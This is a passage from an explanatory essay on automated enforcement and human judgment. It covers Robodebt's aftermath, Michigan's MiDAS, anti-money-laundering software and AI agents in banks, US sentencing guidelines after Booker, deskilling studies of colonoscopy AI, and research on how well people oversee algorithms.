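Compensation is slow because people have to examine debts that software produced in bulk. Claimants who accept a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped averaging incomes. Recipients also had to come forward again. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who did not register would lose the right to compensation.

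The government had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion from the scheme and its later extensions. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved about $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind back, a net loss of $565 million. The 2026 settlement could bring that loss to about $1.1 billion. The New Daily puts the total cost at more than $2.4 billion, presumably because it also counts refunds or cancelled debts.

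Two mothers gave evidence to the Royal Commission on behalf of sons who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide. The Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths but accepted that nobody could reliably count them.

### Changes since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address specific failures. It recommended that ministers see any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law, which would have revealed the missing 2014 objections. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal's successor publish important welfare decisions so that a department can't keep a ruling against it from being known beyond that case. Frontline staff would have a way to report problems, and managers would have to respond.

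The Australian Government's formal response promised to put people "back at the centre of human services." The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that by February 2026 the government had made the changes to Cabinet proposals and dealings with the Ombudsman. These are sensible answers to the problem of ignored warnings, but they depend on officials being willing to follow them. In 2014, Social Services already had rules requiring it to share important legal advice with other agencies, and it did not follow them.

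Automation itself has changed less. The Royal Commission wanted the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules that outside experts could check, and a body to audit the systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government agreed only to consider both. An April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily complained that neither existed. It also described newer assessment systems in which a reviewer who finds a mistake can only order a fresh assessment, and the software then decides again. If that is accurate, those reviewers have less power than Carney had in 2017, when he could at least forbid averaging in the case before him.

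Carney, who has since written about the reforms as a scholar, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that they protect individual rights better and may help with wider harms, but do little about the structural reasons for such schemes. One reason, according to the Royal Commission, was the political appeal of promising savings from people on welfare, and auditing the software would not remove that appeal.

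Better data could make some of the dispute unnecessary. Australian employers now report wages through Single Touch Payroll each time they pay their staff. A program that uses records of the student's earnings in each fortnight does not need to estimate them from her annual total, so automation could become more accurate than the old manual reviews. Someone would still have to deal with employers' mistakes.

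Michigan returned some of the work to people, with mixed results. Between January 2020 and December 2022, as claims surged during the pandemic, the state's unemployment agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9 percent of them after a manual review. But rules in MiDAS helped to close most of 2.1 million fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, which draws on a state audit. Claimants in about 800,000 investigations were still waiting for a decision, and in nearly 80 percent of those cases the agency had paid nothing. Some of these claims were no doubt fraudulent, but delay can hurt an honest claimant almost as much as a false accusation.

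The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told the state's auditors that its ageing software and dependence on the vendor had affected how quickly and well it could make necessary changes. It therefore had the authority to correct MiDAS but relied partly on the vendor to do so. In December 2023, ten years after the automatic fraud findings began, the agency was planning to replace the system. *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) also describes a new fraud bureau under an attorney and a crackdown that had led to charges against 162 people and 90 convictions. Unlike the findings that MiDAS issued, those convictions required proof in court or an admission by the defendant.

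## Compliance software in banks

Banks enforce the law against money laundering on the state's behalf. They must monitor customers' payments for signs that someone is disguising the proceeds of crime, and report anything suspicious. Software does most of the monitoring, as content filters do at Meta, but people have usually decided what to do about each suspicious payment.

In 2001, the US Congress required financial institutions to have anti-money-laundering (AML) programmes. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers the law and receives the banks' reports. Each programme needs internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training, according to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026).

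### From a payment to a report

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday and again on Thursday. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a monitoring program may flag repeated deposits just below that sum. The flag, which banks call an alert, goes to an analyst, who looks at the account's history and may ask the owner where the cash came from. If the café has always taken that much in a week, she clears the alert and records why. Otherwise she escalates it to an investigator, and the bank may end up filing a suspicious activity report with FinCEN.

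Many banks also use statistical models, which score accounts or payments by their resemblance to past cases. These models can combine many weak signs that nobody listed, whereas the author of a rule has to think of the pattern first.

The bank often never learns whether its suspicion was right. This makes it harder for analysts to improve their judgment, because people improve with practice mainly when they find out about their mistakes. A Wikipedia patroller who wrongly reverts an edit may hear about it the same day, while an analyst who clears a launderer may never hear of him again. When Congress reformed the law in 2020, one of its aims was more routine feedback between banks, regulators and law enforcement.

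### Why most alerts are false

Money laundering is rare, so even a good model produces mostly false alerts. In an invented example, a bank handles a million payments in a month, and 1,000 of them are laundering. Its model flags 90 percent of the laundering and 1 percent of the honest payments.

| | Payments | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
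| All | 1,000,000 | 10,890 | 989,110 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, or 8.3 percent, are right. In general, if *b* is the share of payments that are laundering, *c* the share of laundering that the model catches, and *f* the share of honest payments that it flags, the share of alerts that are right is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, *f* matters much more than *c*. Catching all the laundering would raise the share of correct alerts only to 9.1 percent, but flagging 0.1 percent of honest payments instead of 1 percent would raise it to 47 percent.

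An analyst at this bank who cleared every alert unread would be right 92 percent of the time. Her accuracy would look good, but every laundered payment would go through. Automation bias is a danger where software is usually right, but most of these alerts are wrong, so the more likely danger is that people stop taking them seriously.

Measured rates for real systems depend on what researchers count, but the pattern is similar. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested ways of choosing which alerts to escalate. A baseline of fixed rules and thresholds escalated 78 percent of the truly suspicious alerts, but only 18 percent of the alerts it escalated were truly suspicious.

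### Bamberger's objection

Kenneth Bamberger's 2010 law review article *Technologies of Compliance* is the best-known critique of compliance software. He wrote it after the financial crisis about risk-management software in general, of which anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring is one kind. Caroline Bradley summarised it for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review new scholarship.

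He starts by noting that regulators often prefer principles, such as a duty to report suspicious payments, to detailed rules. A program that raises alerts needs a more definite trigger, such as two cash deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 within a week. Whoever picks those numbers has interpreted the law and turned the principle into a rule, which defeats the regulators' purpose in choosing a principle.

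Bovens and Zouridis noticed the same shift of discretion to programmers in Dutch government agencies. Bamberger also objects that in finance the people interpreting the rules are "private third-parties invisible to regulators." They develop compliance software in private, whereas legislatures and agencies make their rules in public. The Dutch students whose travel expenses an agency's software assessed incorrectly could go to court, but nobody sues when compliance software fails to raise an alert.

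Managers may not understand the interpretation either, since the experts who produce a system communicate imperfectly. They can then easily mistake a completed process for a managed risk. A manager who sees that staff have closed every alert on time may conclude that the bank is safe, although launderers whom no rule covers trigger no alerts. Bamberger concludes that the systems meant to manage risk become a source of it. His remedies include more transparency, regulators with better technical skills, and explicit room for human judgment.

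His argument needs some adjustment for money laundering, because the analyst brings the principle back when she asks whether the café's deposits are suspicious. Meeting a numerical test does not settle that question. But she asks it only about the payments that the software flags, which are about 1 percent of all payments in the invented bank, and the software's settings determine which payments those are.

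### What European supervisors found

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, surveyed 52 supervisory authorities for EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025). One section has the heading "The unthinking use of RegTech creates ML/TF risks." (RegTech is technology for complying with regulations, and ML/TF stands for money laundering and terrorist financing.) These are the shares of authorities that saw a significant problem of each kind:

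| Problem with compliance software | Share of authorities |
|---|---|
| Outsourcing | 55% |
| Automation without adequate safeguards | 46% |
| Too little in-house skill and experience | 36% |
| Many firms relying on a few products | 32% |

About a third of the supervisors also said some firms had not tested their software adequately, could not explain it or could not show that it worked. These are opinions, but they fit Bamberger's account well.

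The EBA also has a database of serious weaknesses that supervisors report. In 2023 and 2024 it recorded 277 involving compliance technology, across more than half of the institutions in the database. The EBA's press release, *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025), describes this as over half of serious compliance failures, although the figure is a share of institutions, not failures. Neither version shows that software makes banks worse at compliance. Institutions enter the database because something went wrong, and if nearly all of them use such software, it will feature in many failures whatever the cause. In the same survey, 29 percent of authorities identified good practices in its use.

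### Defensive reports and closed accounts

A bank that neglects its duties risks a large penalty. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, a record for a broker-dealer, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A bank that reports an innocent customer risks much less, so its staff have a motive to report whenever they are in doubt, which is called defensive reporting. Outsiders can hardly measure it, because the reports are confidential and a defensive one looks like any other.

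An analyst who doubts an alert but escalates it to protect herself is no longer exercising the judgment that her job supposedly requires. Worry about her career, rather than the software, stops her. If this is common, false alerts waste time and also discourage analysts from using their judgment. The Federal Reserve's proposed rule of July 2026 might help, since supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and worry less about isolated ones. Missing one launderer would then be less of a threat to an analyst's career.

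Banks can also protect themselves by de-risking, which means closing accounts or turning away whole groups of people without assessing the risk that each person poses. In an EBA survey, 80 percent of authorities said that unwarranted de-risking was declining or no longer an issue in their country. But supervisors may not hear from everyone who loses an account, so a count of closures would be better evidence.

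Customers whose accounts are closed have had trouble contesting the decision, much like people banned from Facebook without learning which post was to blame. American law forbids banks to reveal that they have filed a report. In September 2026, five US agencies said in a joint statement that banks may still discuss the underlying facts. They can tell a customer that suspected fraud may be the reason for a closure, or ask what a payment was for. The statement changed no legal requirement, so any bank that had kept silent about the facts was more cautious than the law required. Such a conversation helps both the café owner and the analyst, who gets information that isn't in any payment record.

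### The case for better software

The strongest practical argument for machine-learning models is that they can raise far fewer alerts than fixed rules. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) works through a hypothetical case in which fixed rules raise about 533,000 alerts a day. If an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alert and works six productive hours a day, the company would need almost 30,000 analysts. With fewer analysts, it would have to pick alerts arbitrarily, which would bias the choice of cases. A model set to flag only the most likely cases would raise about 255 alerts a day, enough for 12 to 14 analysts.

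That is a persuasive case for replacing crude software with better software. It is a weaker case for replacing people, since a program generated all 533,000 alerts. The smaller number also has a drawback, because a model with these settings is meant to surface only the alerts most likely to be right, not to find most of the laundering.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software already in use that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The share of alerts worth investigating rose from 61 percent to more than 89 percent, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Analysts therefore received roughly 270 useful alerts a month instead of 130, and 33 false ones instead of 82. These figures cover only accounts that the system flagged, so they do not show how many mules it missed.

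A language model also writes an explanation of each alert. In feedback sessions, analysts said the explanations reduced their mental effort and drew attention to "specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor." They also described a new use for their own judgment. If an account behaved oddly but had not yet moved much money, they could watch it for a few weeks instead of dismissing the alert.

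These analysts thought the software helped them notice more. They may be right, but people are poor judges of whether they still check a machine's reasoning, and the analysts gave their opinions to a project that was evaluating its own system. Less mental effort could mean less drudgery or less thought. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust the machine's output.

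### AI agents that investigate alerts

The European Banking Authority reports that in autumn 2024 only about 10 percent of EU banks were even testing general-purpose AI for uses such as anti-money laundering. By 2026 some banks were using AI agents to investigate alerts by gathering records and drafting conclusions. Crosman (2026) reports in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* that First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO) says its agents halve the time needed to research an alert.

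Letting an agent decide how to handle an alert is a bigger step, and the evidence so far is against it. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports a December test of 14 leading models on 79 investigations. To pass, a model had to make the right escalation decision and leave an accurate record that the bank could defend. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43 percent of the time. On average, the models matched human analysts' decisions in 65 percent of attempts, but only 28 percent of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. In cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13 percent.

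Bretton AI, which ran the test, sells AI services to banks, so it has an interest in how people see this market. It also counted the analysts' decisions as correct. By that standard, eight of the models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity, but if the analysts had been escalating defensively, some of those misses were not mistakes.

For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70 percent of wrong decisions came from bad judgment rather than bad data. They could find the warning signs and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* similarly reports that a language model working alone was worse at choosing alerts than older machine-learning methods, while a system that also had to retrieve evidence and check its reasoning did best. Both results concern particular models and set-ups, and the models are improving quickly.

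If the agent were much better, the main danger would become automation bias in the analyst who signs off its work. Most alerts are false, so an agent that recommends clearing them would nearly always be right, and the analyst would get used to agreeing.

### What regulators ask for

Supervisors could counter these problems by making banks prove that their software works, but American regulators asked for less proof in 2026. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance covers testing, validation and vendor products, but banks that do not follow it will face no supervisory criticism. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models.

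The guidance applies to statistical models. It excludes software that follows fixed rules, the oldest kind of monitoring software. It also excludes the newest kind, generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call too new and fast-changing. Banks must still have an independent party test their AML programme as a whole, so they cannot ignore a broken system.

According to Morrison Foerster (2026), FinCEN's proposed rule from the same month encourages banks to try machine learning and generative AI, and treats innovation as possible evidence that a programme is effective. A bank can use software for most of the work, but by statute the duty to run the programme must stay with persons in the United States whom regulators can reach.

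More specific guidance on AI followed, most of it as questions. In June, regulators were asking banks how they used AI but were not prescribing anything, according to sources in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

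The OCC (2026) then gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence," a term from an October executive order. The framework's main principle is that controls could increase with the harm an agent might do, however simple the technology. A basic agent that can send payments may need closer human oversight than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that logic, an agent that can permanently close an alert should get more scrutiny than one that gathers records, although the framework leaves this to examiners' judgment.

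Examiners must also be able to act on what they find. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Working without the software

If a bank with experienced analysts lost its monitoring software, it could probably still judge the café owner's deposits, but it would have much more trouble noticing them because nobody could read a million payments a month. Tip-offs from branch staff and police would still bring in some cases.

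Some firms could not judge the cases properly even with the software. When the EBA reviewed the supervision of a small group of financial technology firms, it found that the firms often had too few staff to handle the alerts, and that some staff lacked the skill to analyse them. Both problems were worst at fast-growing firms. This is probably not deskilling, since a new firm may never have had the skills. If most banks used the same handful of products, a bank that was unhappy with its software would have few alternatives, and a flaw in one product could let the same laundering through at many banks.

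PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that supervisors also struggle to hire and are building their own AI agents. The OCC used AI to help prepare its framework for examiners, though a person reviewed, edited and approved it. Such tools may let a small staff examine more banks, but if examiners and banks rely on similar models, both may miss the same problems.

A bank could apply the withdrawal test to its analysts by giving them old alerts without the score or the machine's explanation. Checking what the software misses is much harder. In the invented bank, 100 laundered payments are among the 989,110 that the model did not flag, so an analyst would have to examine about 10,000 of them to expect to find one, which would take more than 3,300 hours at 20 minutes each. A quicker check is to feed the system payment patterns from proven laundering cases and count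 how many it flags, but this tests only for methods that somebody has already caught.

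## Whether human judgment survives beside automatic decisions

From 1987 to 2005, federal judges in the United States sentenced offenders largely by a table. Then the Supreme Court made the table advisory, and the judges got much of their discretion back. Researchers have measured how judges sentenced before the table bound them, while it did, and afterwards. This makes the case the nearest thing to a large test of whether officials can still exercise judgment after a binding rule is withdrawn. But people applied the table, so the case cannot show how anyone reacts to a machine.

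### The sentencing grid

Before 1987, a federal judge could choose any sentence the statute allowed, and appeals courts could rarely review the choice. In a 1974 study, federal judges read identical case files, and one judge gave a defendant three years while another gave the same defendant twenty. In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that would reduce such differences.

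Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, explains how the guidelines work. The judge assigns the crime to one of 43 offence levels and the offender to one of six criminal history categories. The cell where the two meet gives a range in months, and the top of the range exceeds the bottom by six months or 25 percent, whichever is more. Kidnapping, for example, starts at level 32. In the table below, each row adds one fact to the row above:

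| Fact | Offence level | History category | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man with no record kidnaps someone | 32 | I | 121–151 |
| He used a gun | 34 | I | 151–188 |
| He had an earlier two-year prison sentence | 34 | II | 168–210 |
| He accepts responsibility and pleads guilty early | 31 | II | 121–151 |

The judge could choose freely within those last 30 months, but had to find aggravating or mitigating circumstances to go outside them. A program could do the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide whether the man had used a gun.

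In January 2005, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. It kept the guidelines as advice. In 2007 it ruled that appeals courts could no longer presume that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable, and that judges could reject a guideline simply because they disagreed with its policy.

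### What judges did with their discretion

Judges started using their new freedom immediately after *Booker*. Yang's monthly figures show that the share of sentences below the range jumped and then kept rising. But by 2009 the share had only returned to about where it stood before 2003, when Congress made such sentences harder to defend on appeal. Judges had never entirely stopped departing from the table, so they already had some experience of doing it.

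Twenty years after *Booker*, most federal sentences are still close to the guideline range or to what prosecutors request. In fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, 51.5 percent of sentences were within the range. Another 25.2 percent were below it at the government's request, often because the defendant had helped with another case. Only 18.6 percent were below the range without such a request, and 4.8 percent were above it.

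Judges who sentence within the guideline range may be deferring to it, or they may think it is about right. People's estimates tend to move towards the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) describes the guidelines as the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range Over Time*, the share of sentences within the range fell from 51.4 percent in 2019 to 41.9 percent in 2022 and then recovered. Judges' skill is unlikely to have changed that fast in both directions, so a changing mix of cases is a likelier cause.

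Yang also measured how much a sentence depends on which judge the defendant gets. She used courthouses that assign cases at random, so differences between judges' average sentences cannot come from one judge getting worse criminals. Her "harsher" judge is one standard deviation more severe than the courthouse average, or tougher than about five colleagues in six. Her "lenient" judge is one standard deviation above the average in how often he or she goes below the range without a government request.

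| Period | Extra months from a harsher judge | Extra chance of a sentence below the range from a lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 – April 2003 (binding) | 2.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 – January 2005 (binding, stricter appeals) | 4.0 | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 – November 2007 (advisory) | 4.7 | 5.9 points |
| December 2007 – September 2009 (advisory, weaker appeals) | 5.3 | 7.4 points |

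Yang concludes that differences between judges have doubled since the guidelines became advisory. The right-hand column supports a link with *Booker* fairly well. The middle column is less convincing, because half the increase came while the guidelines still bound judges. Without cases that carried mandatory minimum sentences, the four figures are 1.6, 3.2, 2.4 and 3.3 months, and nearly all the increase came before *Booker*.

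Prosecutors probably caused some of the changes in sentencing. In the published version of the study, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Yang finds that prosecutors seem to decide whether to bring charges that carry a mandatory minimum partly based on who the judge is. Lynch (2019), who interviewed people working in several federal districts, likewise concludes that judges' discretion does not fully explain the changes.

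Yang cites earlier researchers who estimated that the expected gap between two judges' sentences was 4.9 months, or 17 percent, just before the guidelines and 3.9 months, or 11 percent, in their first years. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, Yang's last figure corresponds to a gap of about six months. That is more than before the guidelines, but sentences had also become much longer. The average was about 29 months in 1986–87, while after *Booker* it was 62 months in one group of eastern states and 84 months in a neighbouring group. As a share of the sentence, judges probably differed less after they regained discretion than before they lost it. This comparison is rough because the studies used different methods and courts.

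Consistency is also an incomplete measure of judgment, since judges can agree on a sentence that is too long. The law professor Douglas Berman told Law360 that disparity had "generally been driven by judges aspiring to be more lenient" than overly severe guidelines. Amy Baron-Evans and Kate Stith argue that *Booker* improved the quality of sentencing. Federal trial judges seem to agree. In a 2010 survey, 75 percent preferred the advisory system and 3 percent the binding one, though few officials would choose to have less discretion.

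Judges used some of this discretion in ways that are harder to defend. Cohen and Yang found that judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents differ in how they sentence Black defendants compared with others, and that the difference grows when judges have more discretion. Yang reports that the Sentencing Commission thought *Booker* widened the racial gap overall, while other scholars found no significant change in sentence length.

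### Judges who never worked under binding guidelines

If years of following sentencing guidelines weaken judgment, judges who served before *Booker* should have been slower to use the freedom it gave them than judges appointed afterward. At first sight, Yang's results fit this prediction. In comparable cases in the same courthouse, judges appointed after *Booker* were 4.6 percentage points more likely than earlier appointees to sentence below the guideline range without a government request, and 2.4 points more likely to sentence above it. Yang suggests that the guidelines anchored the later appointees less.

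If binding guidelines gradually wore away judges' skill, longer exposure should have had a stronger effect. But among judges appointed while the guidelines were binding, those who had spent more years under them were about as likely as the others to go below the range after *Booker*. A difference in outlook between generations would explain this better. The sample also covers less than five years of new appointments, so it cannot include many new judges.

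Studies disagree on whether judges appointed before 1987, who had sentenced without any table, departed from the guidelines more often than their colleagues. Yang found them somewhat less likely to go below the guideline range. Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011), in *Do Standards of Review Matter?*, found that they departed more often and gave shorter sentences.

Appeals courts adapted less well, according to Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge. In *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review* (2021), she argues that they were uniquely placed to criticise the guidelines and develop principles for sentences outside them, but "largely abdicated those roles." Part of the reason may be that trial judges had an older practice to return to, which some of them remembered, while appeals courts had rarely been able to review sentences before 1987. The Supreme Court had also told appeals courts to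 defer to trial judges, which gave them less to do.

Trial judges' choices have changed the rules. The guidelines contained a list of grounds for departing from the range, but judges increasingly ignored it and used the broader factors in the sentencing statute. In November 2025 the Commission stopped requiring judges to consider the list, according to the National Law Review. Custers expects official discretion to lead to this kind of reform. A program that always applied the list would not have prompted it.

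### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best evidence comes from medicine, and there seems to be no comparable study of enforcement officials who lose access to an automated system. The medical evidence concerns noticing things more than weighing excuses. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer.

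In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 done without AI. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

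This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics filled the free slots from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also criticises this gap and thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after adjustment. The fall was steepest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, and unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The doctors still found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

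Three months is also a very short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had stopped searching as hard, and "deskilling", the usual word for the result, is misleading. More practice without AI, the remedy for a lost skill, might not have helped the Polish doctors, because they were already working without it every week.

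Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, carried out something much closer to a withdrawal test. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure than the adenoma rate, so in this table only the figures within a row are comparable:

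| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors were about as good after using AI as before. The plausible change in their odds of finding a polyp ranges from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. A lasting loss as large as the 31 percent fall estimated in Poland is therefore unlikely in Norway, although a smaller one could have gone undetected. The inexperienced doctors did better while the AI was on. Their rate was also higher afterwards than at the start, but by then they were seeing older patients, and after adjustment their odds were almost the same as at the start, so the higher rate is not evidence of learning. Three of these seven doctors also did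 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors switch between working with and without AI and fading once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both their study and the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this explanation. The researchers followed doctors at a Japanese hospital for three years while half of the examination rooms had AI. These doctors also switched back and forth, but their unaided detection did not decline. They may have improved for other reasons during that time, which could have hidden a small loss.

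A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Considering the Norwegian and Japanese results as well, the case for a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is weak.

Even if doctors did lose skill by relying on AI, that loss would have to be weighed against what the AI adds. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) compared American veterans' hospitals that received AI with others that had to wait. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the hospitals with AI and fell slightly at the others. A hospital whose AI never fails can reasonably accept some decline in its doctors' unaided skill.

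### Skills that fade and skills nobody learned

People who have forgotten a skill can usually relearn it faster than beginners can learn it, and they often know what is missing, whereas people who never had the skill may not notice when the machine is wrong. When the machine fails, though, both groups at first appear equally unable to do its work.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports one case of people losing skills and another of people missing a chance to learn them. A group of accountants had used an automated system for more than ten years, and when it was taken away they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Because they had once known the work, a refresher course could plausibly restore their skills. In a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a coding task that required them to learn something new, half of them with an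 AI assistant. In a test afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted group did especially badly at finding errors in code, which someone supervising an AI programmer needs to do.

People can also learn well with a machine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 independent examinations each, all without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. With only three doctors in each group, the gap could easily reflect differences between the individuals. But the contrast with the engineers has a plausible explanation. The coding assistant could do the engineers' task for them, whereas the trainee doctors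 still had to steer the camera, look for themselves and deal with whatever they found, while the AI pointed out what they had missed.

A new welfare officer would learn much more from enforcement software that shows her which facts she overlooked, after she has decided a case, than from software that decides the case and asks her to confirm it. An agency that wants to keep its skills has to watch its recruits more closely than its veterans, because the veterans will do well in any test of unaided judgment for years after the recruits' training has gone wrong. Once the veterans retire, nobody will be left to teach those skills.

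### People who oversee algorithms

Many governments and companies have a person check automated decisions for mistakes. Automation bias makes this harder, and unlike deskilling, it can affect people on their first day with a system. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, put people in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed more of the problems it failed to announce than people without it, who were watching the instruments. Those with the aid also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though the instruments showed the error.

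Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on such oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice from algorithms, reject good advice and cannot reliably tell which is which. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a human in the process makes a faulty algorithm look safe. An agency can then adopt software that it could not otherwise justify, and blame the employee who approved the result when something goes wrong.

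It is difficult to improve on an accurate algorithm by overriding it. Suppose an algorithm gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. If an official overrides 100 cases picked at random, she will correct about 10 mistakes and create about 90. For her to reduce the total number of mistakes, the algorithm must be wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides.

Experiments suggest that many people can't judge well when to rely on an algorithm. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would get into trouble if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's prediction still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge how accurate either it or they had been. In response to the algorithm, they also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them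 more for white ones.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they overruled it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court that took away every judge's power to override would therefore lose the decisions of the few who use it well.

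The best counterexample to Green comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a computerized risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The staff did not know this, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had information of their own, including what the caller had told them, whereas Green and Chen's participants had only a short description of each defendant and no experience of the work.

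This suggests that oversight works better when the overseer knows something the machine does not. The policeman in Modesto had only a photograph, while a bank analyst can phone the customer. But such knowledge is useless without the authority to act on it, and Robodebt's compliance officers had the knowledge but not the authority. Green's account of human weakness does not explain their case, but his warning about false legitimacy may apply to the manual step the minister brought back in 2017.

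Green would not simply remove the human reviewer. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that there is evidence people can oversee it as proposed. The agency would then submit both claims to public review. Laws that require human oversight usually set a weaker test. An agency could gather some of the evidence cheaply by planting wrong recommendations among real ones and counting how many its staff catch. It would have to repeat the exercise years later, because by then many reviewers will never have decided a case without the algorithm.

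## Handing enforcement to AI and the ability to take it back

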